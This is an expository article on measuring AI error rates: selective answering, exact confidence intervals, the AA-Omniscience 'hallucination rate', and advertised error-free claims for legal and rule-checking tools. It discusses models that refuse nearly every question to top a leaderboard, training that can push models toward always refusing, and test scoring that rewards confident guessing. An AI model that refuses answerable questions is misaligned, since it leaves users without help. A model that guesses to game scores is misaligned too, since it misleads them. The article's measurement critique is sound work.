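A published result with very few errors needs the same treatment. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The model saw up to 18 still frames from each video and gave an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Ortiz then tried 25 confidence thresholds on the same 300 questions. The error counts below follow from the published percentages, and the exact two-sided intervals are calculated from those counts.

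| Threshold | Accepted | Coverage | Errors | Selective error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 296 | 98.7% | 70 | 23.6% | 18.9% to 28.9% |
| 0.71 | 191 | 63.7% | 18 | 9.4% | 5.7% to 14.5% |
| 0.92 | 52 | 17.3% | 1 | 1.9% | 0.05% to 10.3% |

The upper end of an exact interval is the error rate at which so few errors would have a probability of only 2.5%. For one error in 52 answers, it is the solution of

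(1 − p)^52 + 52 × p × (1 − p)^51 = 0.025

which is p = 10.3%. The 1.9% is a single wrong answer. If the model had got that question right too, the study would have had a threshold with no errors at 17% coverage, and the upper end would still have been 6.8%.

The top 52 answers do seem more accurate than the other 139 above the 0.71 threshold, which contain 17 errors, or 12%. If the 18 errors had fallen at random among the 191 answers, the top 52 would have contained one or none only about 2% of the time. So the confidence score probably helps distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, but 52 answers are too few to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 8%.

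Ortiz leaves out thresholds that accept fewer than 50 answers because the error rates there are too noisy, and the abstract highlights the 9.4% rather than the 1.9%. That seems sensible. The 25 thresholds also gave less control than a reader might expect, because the model mostly outputs round figures such as 0.7, 0.9 or 1.0. Raising the threshold from 0.71 to 0.83 removed two answers, and raising it to 0.92 removed another 137. No threshold would have given this system 40% coverage.

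### How to manufacture a zero

Anyone with the marked answers to a test can usually produce an error-free result by setting the confidence threshold just above the most confident error, as in the earlier test of ten answers. This works for any system whose most confident answer is right, even if the confidence score is meaningless.

Suppose a system gets 10% of questions wrong and its confidence scores are random. If its answers are ranked by confidence, the chance that the top k are all correct is 0.9^k, and the average number of correct answers before the first error is 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 9. On a test of 1,000 questions, the developer could report no errors at about 0.9% coverage, on average.

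Applying the rule of three exposes this trick, because nine error-free answers give an upper limit of 28% on the error rate. The rule becomes unreliable if the developer tries many scores, prompts or models and reports the longest error-free run. With 20 random scores, the longest run averages more than 30 answers. A run of 29 or more gives a limit below 10%, which is wrong because the true error rate is 10%. One random score produces such a run about 5% of the time, which is the failure rate expected of a 95% limit, but at least one of 20 does so about 62% of the time.

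*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes the same temptation in scientific testing. A scientist screens 100 hypotheses with a procedure that limits false discoveries to 5%, finds only two results, and relaxes the limit to 10% to get more. The 10% guarantee holds only if the scientist chose that limit beforehand. The paper gives bounds that hold at every threshold simultaneously, so a researcher can choose the threshold after seeing the results.

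### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

If the developer sets the threshold on separate data, the ordinary limit on the error rate applies, because the test then covers only one threshold. But labelled cases are expensive, and *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) presents a method for searching for a threshold and obtaining a limit from the same data.

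The user chooses a target error rate and an acceptable probability δ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm sorts m marked examples by confidence, puts the threshold at the middle one, and calculates the exact upper limit on the error rate among the accepted examples. If the limit is below the target, it lowers the threshold to accept more. Otherwise it raises the threshold. Each step halves the remaining range, so the search takes about log₂ m steps. The limit could be wrong at any step, so the algorithm allows each step a failure probability of only δ / log₂ m, which keeps the total at most δ.

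With 1,000 examples, a search that halves the range of thresholds at each step takes ten looks, so δ = 5% allows 0.5% for each. If one look finds 100 accepted cases and no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is 5.2%, compared with 3.0% for a single planned look. Checking all 1,000 possible thresholds with the same kind of correction would raise the limit to 9.4%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's best-known result is for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five guesses. Using about 25,000 images to set the threshold, they guaranteed an error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% probability. On about 25,000 other images, the system answered 59% and got 1.89% of those wrong, or about 280 errors. They called this unprecedented in 2017, and image classifiers have improved greatly since. The system answered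 only 38% of the images when they halved the target to 1%, and 26% when they kept the 2% target but required the first guess to be right. They also note that they did not correct for reporting six or seven targets in each table. The chance that at least one of seven guarantees fails could therefore be 0.7% rather than 0.1%, which is still small.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a search that starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it in a fixed order until the upper limit rises above the target. This search doesn't have to divide δ, because it can go wrong only by passing the first threshold whose true error rate is too high, which happens with probability at most δ. Very strict thresholds accept so few cases that the upper limit is high even without errors. *Learn then Test* (2021), which sets out the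 general theory, excludes thresholds that accept fewer than 25 cases. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies the same exact limit to a language-model judge that may abstain.

Unlike a guarantee by proof, all these methods need a target above zero.

### Two uses from 2026

*When should we trust the annotation?* applies Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to a program that identifies molecules from mass spectra. The program ranks up to 256 candidate molecules for each spectrum. If the right molecule only has to be among the top 20, the algorithm can keep 87% of the spectra and guarantee an error rate of at most 50%. This is slightly better than the program's error rate on all spectra, which is 52%. If the first candidate has to be right, the program is wrong on 87% of all spectra, and the algorithm can guarantee an error rate only on a small subset.

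The observed error rates stayed below every target on the half of the data that the algorithm had not used. But the calculation treats the spectra as independent, and the 17,556 test spectra come from only 2,998 molecules, about six each. If a program tends to get all the spectra of one molecule right or all of them wrong, 600 correct answers from 100 molecules may provide little more information than one correct answer from each. The same caution applies to several scans of one patient or several questions about one document.

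In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) uses exact limits to certify two risks in language models. The first is the share of unanswerable questions that the model answers. The second is the share of answerable questions it would get wrong but still answers. The method uses one score for confidence in the answer and another, read from the model's internal activity, for whether the question has an answer. The model responds only if both scores are high enough. Wagner sets the thresholds on one part of the data, freezes them, certifies them on a second part and tests them on a third.

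The budgets were 15% for unanswerable questions and 50% for wrong answers, with 90% confidence that both hold. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the method met both and kept 75% of the right answers (12 of 16), compared with 31% (5 of 16) for a single confidence threshold. The exact intervals are 48% to 93% and 11% to 59%, so the advantage is plausible but far from settled. A learned combination of the two scores also met both budgets and kept 13 of the 16, but Wagner prefers separate thresholds because it is then clear which risk each one controls.

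These two risks differ from selective error. Llama got 42% of the answerable questions right, and the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If the model kept 75% of its right answers and used up both budgets, about 58% of its answers would be wrong or given to unanswerable questions. The certificate alone would allow this, though the actual figure was probably much lower.

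The samples are so small that one question can decide the outcome. With Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, the system accepted one of the 28 unanswerable questions in the certification data. That put the upper limit at 16%, just over the budget. If the system had accepted none, the limit would have been 10%.

In a separate experiment with real questions from Reddit, Wagner reports that the system accepted none of 77 questions that rested on a false assumption during certification, which gave an upper limit of 3.8%. With the same threshold, it accepted 7 out of 91 on the test data, or 7.7%. Nothing had gone wrong, since chance variation can produce this difference and 7.7% was still well below the target of 15%. Wagner therefore advises quoting the target rather than the much lower limit produced by a zero that occurs by chance. Wagner also tries a grid of other budgets and warns that choosing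 a combination afterwards because it passed would void the guarantee.

### Why a change in the inputs voids the guarantee

All these limits assume that new inputs come from the same source as the marked ones. Suppose 98% of a system's accepted cases are of a common type, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 2% are of a rare type, with an error rate of 30%. The selective error is 1.1%. If the rare type grows to 20% of accepted cases, the selective error rises to 6.4%, although neither the system nor its threshold has changed. A larger test on the old inputs would only have measured the 1.1% more precisely.

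The program in the mass-spectrum study could face a change of this kind in practice. Every candidate list in the study's test data includes the right molecule by construction. In use, the molecule may be missing from the database, and then any answer the program accepts is wrong. The study describes this as an open problem.

The error rate can stay about the same even when the guarantee is void. Ortiz repeated the video test with six frames per question instead of 18. At the 0.71 threshold, coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%, but the selective error hardly changed, from 9.4% to 9.3%. Ortiz regards the result as a failure because the model's median confidence stayed at 0.9 with a third of the frames. His example is a question about how one dog holds another down, which the model answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 from 18 frames and wrongly with a confidence of 0.70 from six. This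 is a fair criticism of the confidence score as a measure of evidence, but the change did no visible harm to someone relying on the threshold, which would have stopped the wrong answer about the dogs. The user could have learned this only from the marked answers to the second test.

An operator can measure coverage, unlike the error rate, without marked answers. A drop in coverage, such as the drop of ten percentage points in the video test, can warn the operator that the inputs have changed and the threshold needs a new test. This warning is unreliable because errors can rise without a drop in coverage. In the example of the common and rare types, the system could keep accepting the same share of inputs while its error rate rose sixfold.

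## A hallucination ranking led by a model that seldom answers

The error rates discussed so far divide wrong answers by all inputs or by the answers a system gave. One widely quoted ranking of language models uses a "hallucination rate", which divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. In 2026 a very small model led that ranking with a rate of 1% because it declined almost every question.

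The ranking comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax to Python libraries. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. The models answer from memory, without a search engine, and the prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better.

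A second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then grades each response. One question asks for the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted. Under the grader's instructions, a guess that follows a refusal also counts as not attempted. For example, if a model says it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, the response counts as not attempted, even though one of the names is right. A model can therefore guess without risk of being marked incorrect, as long as it first says it does not know.

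If c responses are correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the three published figures are:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to get right. That is a reasonable thing to ask about a model's habits, but it is neither the selective error nor the overall error. To get the overall error, one has to multiply it by the share of questions the model did not get right:

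overall error = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The rate can also go up when a model improves. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 40 has a hallucination rate of 20/60, or 33%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it still makes 20 errors, but its rate is now 20/40, or 50%.

### The model with a rate of 1%

In May 2026, the Chinese lab OpenBMB released MiniCPM5-1B, a model with one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) gave it a net score of −1, the highest for its size, and attributed the score to the model declining the vast majority of the questions. Comparable models guessed and scored between −70 and −89. The announcement called declining "the more honest posture".

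By mid-September, OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 1%. The next two models had rates of 12% and 13%. On the model's download page, a user asked why it was beating the leading commercial models and whether this was a mistake. The user thought it might be almost the ideal engine for retrieving knowledge and offered to add the record to the model's documentation.

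OpenBMB replied that many of the questions were beyond a model of this size, which can get a low hallucination rate by often refusing or saying it does not know. The lab said the result was not necessarily a mistake, but it did not mean the model knew a lot, and people should read it together with the answer rate and the accuracy. The lab had not advertised the figure for this reason, whereas some sellers of legal research tools have shown less restraint.

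The published figures show roughly how few of the 6,000 questions the model answered correctly. A net score of −1 means that wrong answers outnumbered right ones by about 1% of the questions, or 60. A hallucination rate that rounds to 1% means at most 90 wrong answers. Given the rounding in both figures, the model got between 30 and 90 questions wrong and at most 60 right. Leaving aside any partially correct responses, at least 60% of its answers were wrong. A program that printed "I don't know" for every question would have scored better on both measures, with a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

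Jackson and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a model that refused every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They considered the problem rare in practice because no model at the time, six months before MiniCPM5-1B arrived, attempted fewer than 42% of the questions.

### A "non-hallucination rate" of 78%

OpenBMB's next model, MiniCPM5-2B, answers more often, which makes its figures easier to misread. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it attempts 29% of the questions, answers 8% of them correctly and has a "Non-Hallucination Rate" of 78%. A reader could easily and mistakenly conclude that 78% of its answers are correct.

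Out of every 100 questions, the model declines 71 and answers 29. It gets 8 right, so 21 of its 29 answers (72%) are not fully correct. About 20 of those 21 are wrong rather than partially correct, because the hallucination rate is 22% of the 92 questions the model did not get right. The published net score of −12 confirms this, as 8 − 20 = −12. The other 78% of those 92 questions are almost all refusals.

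MiniCPM5-2B's refusals seem to have removed more wrong answers than right ones. Qwen3.5 9B, a larger model that attempts far more questions, gets 16% of all questions right and has a net score of −53, so it gets about 69% wrong. That means 81% of its answers are wrong, compared with 72% for MiniCPM5-2B. But Qwen3.5 9B also gives twice as many right answers, and only a comparison in which both models answered the same share of questions could show which is better at choosing what to decline.

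The next table ranks five models by hallucination rate. The figures for the last three come from the data behind an earlier, March 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM5-1B | 1% | at most 1% | about 1% | at least 60% | −1 |
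| MiniCPM5-2B | 22% | 8% | 20% | 72% | −12 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (non-reasoning) | 25% | 14% | 21% | 61% | −8 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 32% | 0.9% | 32% | 97% | −31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 50% | 55% | 22% | 29% | 33 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the worst hallucination rate of the five, but its answers are by far the most reliable. Gemma 3 270M, which is even smaller than MiniCPM5-1B, gave 52 right answers and 1,931 wrong ones, while Gemini gave 3,315 right and 1,339 wrong. Gemma's rate is lower because the denominator excludes correct answers, and Gemma had so few that nearly all 6,000 questions are counted in it.

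### How the denominator gets lost

People who repeat the rate often misstate its denominator. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter item, defined it as "incorrect answers divided by total answers". The same paragraph gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, its correct and incorrect answers would add up to 142% of the total. The correct denominator is the questions the model did not answer correctly, so it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions. Subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the published net score of 13.

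The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* described the hallucination rate as the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts. Read literally, that would be 100% for every model. Live in the Future, a website, divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. But the 86% applies only to the 43% of questions that the model didn't answer correctly. The correct ratio is 0.86 × 0.43 / 0.57, or about 0.65, so the model gives more right answers than wrong ones. The site's comparison with Claude Opus 4.7 is still correct because both models have an accuracy of about 57%, and GPT-5.5 does make about 2.4 times as many errors per right answer.

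The March 2026 leaderboard also shows that a score of zero can appear without a test result to support it. Its highlights listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus with hallucination rates of 0%, but neither model had an entry in the chart's data. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which announced the benchmark, had reported a rate of 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus. The most likely explanation is that the website turned missing values into zeros and then ranked them first.

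### Two leading models and the price of an error

Among much stronger models, declining more often can be a real advantage. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), published on 30 September, compared Google's new model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on version 1 of the benchmark. Argon was 50% accurate with a hallucination rate of 15%, while Astra was 63% accurate with a hallucination rate of 51%. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43.

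Argon therefore got 15% of the other 50% wrong, or 7.5% of all questions. Astra got 51% of the other 37% wrong, or 19% of all questions. On the whole test, Astra gave about 780 more right answers than Argon and about 680 more wrong ones. Which model did better depends on how many right answers it takes to make up for a wrong one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a way to set that price. The tester chooses a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

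p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A model that wants the highest score should therefore answer when it is more than t confident and otherwise decline. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, as in the AA-Omniscience net score. A target of 75% gives 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and a target of 90% gives 9. This is Chow's rule in different units, since a penalty of 9 amounts to counting a refusal as one tenth of an error.

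Rescoring the two models gives the following results, in points per 100 questions.

| Penalty per error | Confidence target | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra | Declining everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 63 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 42.5 | 44 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 27.5 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −17.5 | −107 | 0 |

(At a penalty of 1, the results differ slightly from the published 42 and 43 because the percentages are rounded.) Astra scores higher when the penalty for an error is less than about 1.1 right answers, and Argon scores higher above that. The net score uses a penalty of 1, just below that threshold, so the near-tie is little help in choosing between them. Astra would be more useful to someone who checks every answer anyway, but someone who cannot check would be better off with Argon. Errors make up about 13% of Argon's right and wrong answers combined, compared with 23% of Astra's.

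At a penalty of 9, both models score worse than a model that declines everything, and worse than MiniCPM5-1B, which would score between −5 and −14. This ranking is correct if one error does as much harm as nine right answers do good, but it would be a strange basis for calling MiniCPM5-1B the better model.

### Telling the model the price

The rescoring is somewhat unfair to Argon and Astra, because their prompts didn't state the penalty for an error. They might have declined more if the prompts had stated the penalty of 9. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deliberately applies a penalty of 4 without stating it in the prompt, to measure how products that answer questions from a collection of documents behave as sold.

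Kalai and colleagues want the penalty for a wrong answer stated in the prompt so that a model can adapt to it. If the penalty is hidden, a model that declines often will win at high penalties and one that seldom declines will win at low penalties, and no model can be best at all of them unless it is always right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested stated penalties on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

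The same study tested a simple remedy in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. When the researchers scored only accuracy and did not mention a penalty, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered the score. When they stated the penalty, the remedy raised the score at every penalty level. (At a penalty of zero, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.) A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that made the models more reliable.

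Smaller models respond much less to a stated penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters. With a confidence target of 75% in the prompt, they declined 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91%. A higher target should have made the models decline more, but when it rose from 50% to 90%, the share they declined fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

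These models responded strongly to the wording and hardly at all to the stakes. The AA-Omniscience prompt also invites the model to say it does not know, so a high refusal rate there could partly reflect the same sensitivity. Moon's results cover short questions and models of up to 32 billion parameters, so they may not hold for Argon or Astra. The four larger models in the study by Kalai and colleagues did at least move in the right direction.

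Moon also tried selective answering, releasing an answer only if a calibrated confidence score was above the target. Coverage then fell as the target rose, as it should, from 46% at a target of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The method needs marked answers to calibrate the score. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it scored lower at the 75% target than declining every question would have.

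Training with one fixed penalty, as in TruthRL, gives a model one fixed level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a single model to follow whatever confidence target the user states.

### The case for rewarding refusals

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues for rewarding refusals using SimpleQA results from two OpenAI models, both now old. The first three rows below are OpenAI's figures, and the others are calculated from them.

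| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Wrong, of answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Hallucination rate as in AA-Omniscience | 33% | 99% |
| Net score at a penalty of 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy. But for every 100 questions, it answers 51 more than the other model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. Hardly anyone who had to use the answers would prefer o4-mini.

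When a test gives no credit for "I don't know", even a poor guess is always the better strategy. In OpenAI's example, a model asked for someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right if it guesses a random date, and no chance if it leaves the answer blank. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting ignorance. Developers choose training data and methods partly by such scores, so the scores encourage guessing as well as reflect it. A few special tests for hallucination can't offset this while all the others reward guessing.

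Even with better knowledge, a model can avoid errors on some questions only by declining, because no one could find the answers. Detecting gaps in its knowledge may also be easier for a model than filling them. OpenAI observes that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can answer a question in Māori by saying that it doesn't know the language, while a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate how reliable its answer is.

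On this view, MiniCPM5-1B behaves as a small model should. Llama 3.2 1B, which is about the same size, got 416 of the AA-Omniscience questions right and about 3,730 wrong in the March data, or about nine wrong answers to hard factual questions for every right one. Refusal is also more useful when another system can take over. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate may suit products with search tools, because a model that detects when it lacks an answer can pass the question on.

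### What a free refusal encourages

The objection is that refusals also have a downside, and that a developer will overuse them if the score doesn't reflect it. The hallucination rate, like overall error, doesn't reflect it at all, because declining a question never raises the rate, even if the model could have answered correctly.

Declining a question lowers the net score if the model would have answered correctly, but a weak model loses few points this way. Llama 3.2 1B has a net score of −55, and its developer could raise this to 0 by making it decline everything. If it kept guessing as often, reaching 0 would require turning more than 1,600 wrong answers into right ones. Llama's 416 right answers also suggest that a model of this size can store several hundred of the facts in the test, whereas MiniCPM5-1B gave at most 60 right answers. MiniCPM5-1B may have declined many questions it could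 have answered, and neither its hallucination rate nor its net score would show this.

Training can also push a model toward refusing. Moon cites work by Che and colleagues (2026) in which a model that is allowed to refuse during reinforcement learning can end up always refusing. OpenBMB lists closed-book question sets in MiniCPM5-1B's reinforcement learning data, and that training may be why the model answers so seldom.

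Jackson and colleagues suggest a lower penalty of half a point per error. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of 0, while a model that refused everything would still score 0. This would move models that often refuse down the ranking, but it would also reward answering whenever a model is more than one third confident, which seems low for questions about law or medicine. Artificial Analysis accepts that the right penalty depends on the task, and wrote in its 2025 announcement that models should never make up facts, but that attempts that might fail are useful in other work, such as writing code.

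The objection seems decisive against ranking models by hallucination rate alone, but it is much weaker against the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. Under their proposal, a model that refuses everything scores 0 at every penalty, and a model that knows a lot can score higher at most penalties. They also include a penalty of zero, where the prompt asks for a best guess and a model that habitually refuses would visibly fail.

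### Version 1.1

All the AA-Omniscience figures above are from version 1. Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 in October 2026, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the new version among the tests that make up the company's overall index of model ability. Version 1.1 leaves out "saturated" questions, which no longer separate the models, and most models score lower on it for that reason alone. Figures from the two versions therefore can't be compared directly.

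As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, also from Google, is next at 11%, followed by Command A+ at 14%. MiniCPM5-1B is not among the three lowest, and the leaderboard includes no explanation. The model's rate may have risen on the new questions, or Artificial Analysis may have stopped listing it.

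Argon's rate fell from 15% on version 1 to 4%, but this does not show that the model improved. The removal of saturated questions does not obviously explain the drop either. If nearly every model gets those questions right, Argon can't have made many of its errors on them. The grading or the model itself may also have changed.

Carbon leads the new version with a net score of 54. That score and its hallucination rate imply that it gets about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Argon is not in the top three on net score, and third place has 46, so with a hallucination rate of 4% it can't have got more than about 49% right.

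## Commercial claims of error-free legal research and rule checking

LexisNexis, which together with Thomson Reuters dominates legal research in the United States, advertised that its AI tool provides "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Amazon claims "up to 99% verification accuracy" for a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. Both figures depend on what the seller counts as an error and the total it divides by, and readers can recalculate both figures using published tests.

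### What the legal tools promised

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) collected advertising for legal research tools and then tested the tools. Each tool searches its company's legal database and passes the documents it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said it avoids hallucinations by relying on trusted content, and one of its executives said this method reduces them "to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought, said its tool either answers from reliable sources or does not answer.

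LexisNexis promised less than the slogan suggests, because a citation counts as free of hallucination if it links to a real document, even one that doesn't support the answer. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would meet this standard. When they asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it named a real case that a different judge had decided.

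### The Stanford test

The researchers, most of them at Stanford, put together 202 questions, copying 40 from existing collections and writing or adapting the rest. They registered the questions publicly before the test so that they could not pick questions afterwards to suit the results. Eighty were general questions of law, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 concerned particular courts or recent changes in the law. The other 52 were 22 questions that rested on a false premise and 30 that asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. In spring 2024, the team put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI.

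Legally trained graders sorted each response into one of three groups:

- Accurate: the response is correct and cites sources that support it.
- Hallucinated: the response contains a false statement, or cites a source that does not support it.
- Incomplete: the tool refuses, gives an irrelevant answer, or gives a correct answer without citing sources.

A further grader, who had not seen the first grades, checked 48 responses and agreed on 85% of them.

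The table's last column gives the selective error if every incomplete response counts as an abstention. The column before it gives the hallucination rate, which is the overall error.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, of accurate and hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

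Ask Practical Law AI has the same overall error as the best tool, but its selective error is about as high as the worst tool's. It gave few false answers because it answered few questions, and nearly half of its answers were false or wrongly sourced. If Lexis+ AI had declined questions at random until it answered equally few, its overall error would have fallen to about 8%.

The 46% is approximate. It rests on about 75 answers, so its 95% interval is roughly 34% to 58%. Some incomplete responses were correct answers without citations, and counting them as answers would lower the figure. But the graders marked a refusal as correct if the question had a false premise and the tool said it had found no relevant sources. Ask Practical Law AI refused most of the false-premise questions, so some of its "accurate" responses may have been refusals, and excluding them would raise the figure.

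Many of the tool's refusals were justified, because it searches only articles on legal practice by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not cases or statutes, and so often had nothing to answer from. But it was poor at detecting when its articles didn't cover a question. For a bar exam question about an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, it retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, although the issue was negligence.

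Whether those refusals were worthwhile depends on how much harm a hallucination does. If an accurate answer earns one point and an incomplete one earns none, Ask Practical Law AI outscores Westlaw's tool only when the penalty for a hallucination exceeds about 1.4 points. At that penalty both tools score below zero, so a lawyer would do better using neither. Lexis+ AI scores above zero until the penalty reaches about 3.8 points.

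Answer length also affects these rates, because one false statement makes a whole response count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A tool can therefore lower its hallucination rate by writing shorter answers, even if it never refuses a question.

### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, in May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool because Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access. LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) quotes a critic who told the researchers to test the actual legal research tool. Thomson Reuters also objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes. That seems a fair objection to using that tool's refusals to answer as evidence about Westlaw, although Magesh and colleagues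 note that the company marketed the underlying database for general legal research.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they asked it the same questions. LawNext's *In redo of its study, Stanford finds Westlaw's AI hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI. Mike Dahn, Westlaw's head of product management, replied in a post that Practice Source republished in part. He said internal testing, based on how customers use the product, showed about 90% accuracy.

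Different treatment of refusals cannot fully explain the gap between 90% and 42%. Even if every incomplete response counted as accurate, Westlaw's tool would have scored only 67% in the Stanford test. The remaining difference must come from the questions, the grading or the version of the product. Magesh and colleagues made their questions hard on purpose and say that their rates do not estimate how often the tools fail in everyday use. Dahn's figure could be right for ordinary questions, but a buyer would need to see the questions and grading rules behind it to check.

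LexisNexis (2024) promoted the first version's results as a win over its competitor, including the finding that Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated more than twice as often when it did answer. With the next version of its own tool, the company said it promised "not perfection" but that all linked citations would be hallucination-free.

These results describe products from spring 2024, although the journal version appeared in 2025. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns about the age of the versions tested and reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, which the lawyer had apparently used after August 2025. A single brief is not enough to estimate an error rate for the newer tools.

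### How Amazon turns rules into logic

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks service has a narrower task than legal research. A company uploads a policy, such as its rules on parental leave, and the service checks whether a chatbot's answers follow from it. The 99% figure appears in the headline of *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure.

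AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* explains the process with a rule about parental leave. Language models first turn the policy into variables and if-then rules:

if isFullTime and tenureMonths > 12, then eligibleForParentalLeave

Suppose an employee says they work full time and have been at the company for 18 months, and the chatbot tells them they are eligible for parental leave. Several language models separately translate this exchange into premises (isFullTime is true, tenureMonths is 18) and a claim (eligibleForParentalLeave is true). A solver, a program for logical proofs, then checks whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules. In this case it does, so the result is "valid".

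The service withholds that result when the claim contradicts the rules, or is true in some circumstances and false in others. It also does so when the premises contradict each other or the policy, when the text is too long or concerns something the policy has no variables for, and when the language models disagree about the translation. A company can set how much agreement to require, and AWS describes this setting as a trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

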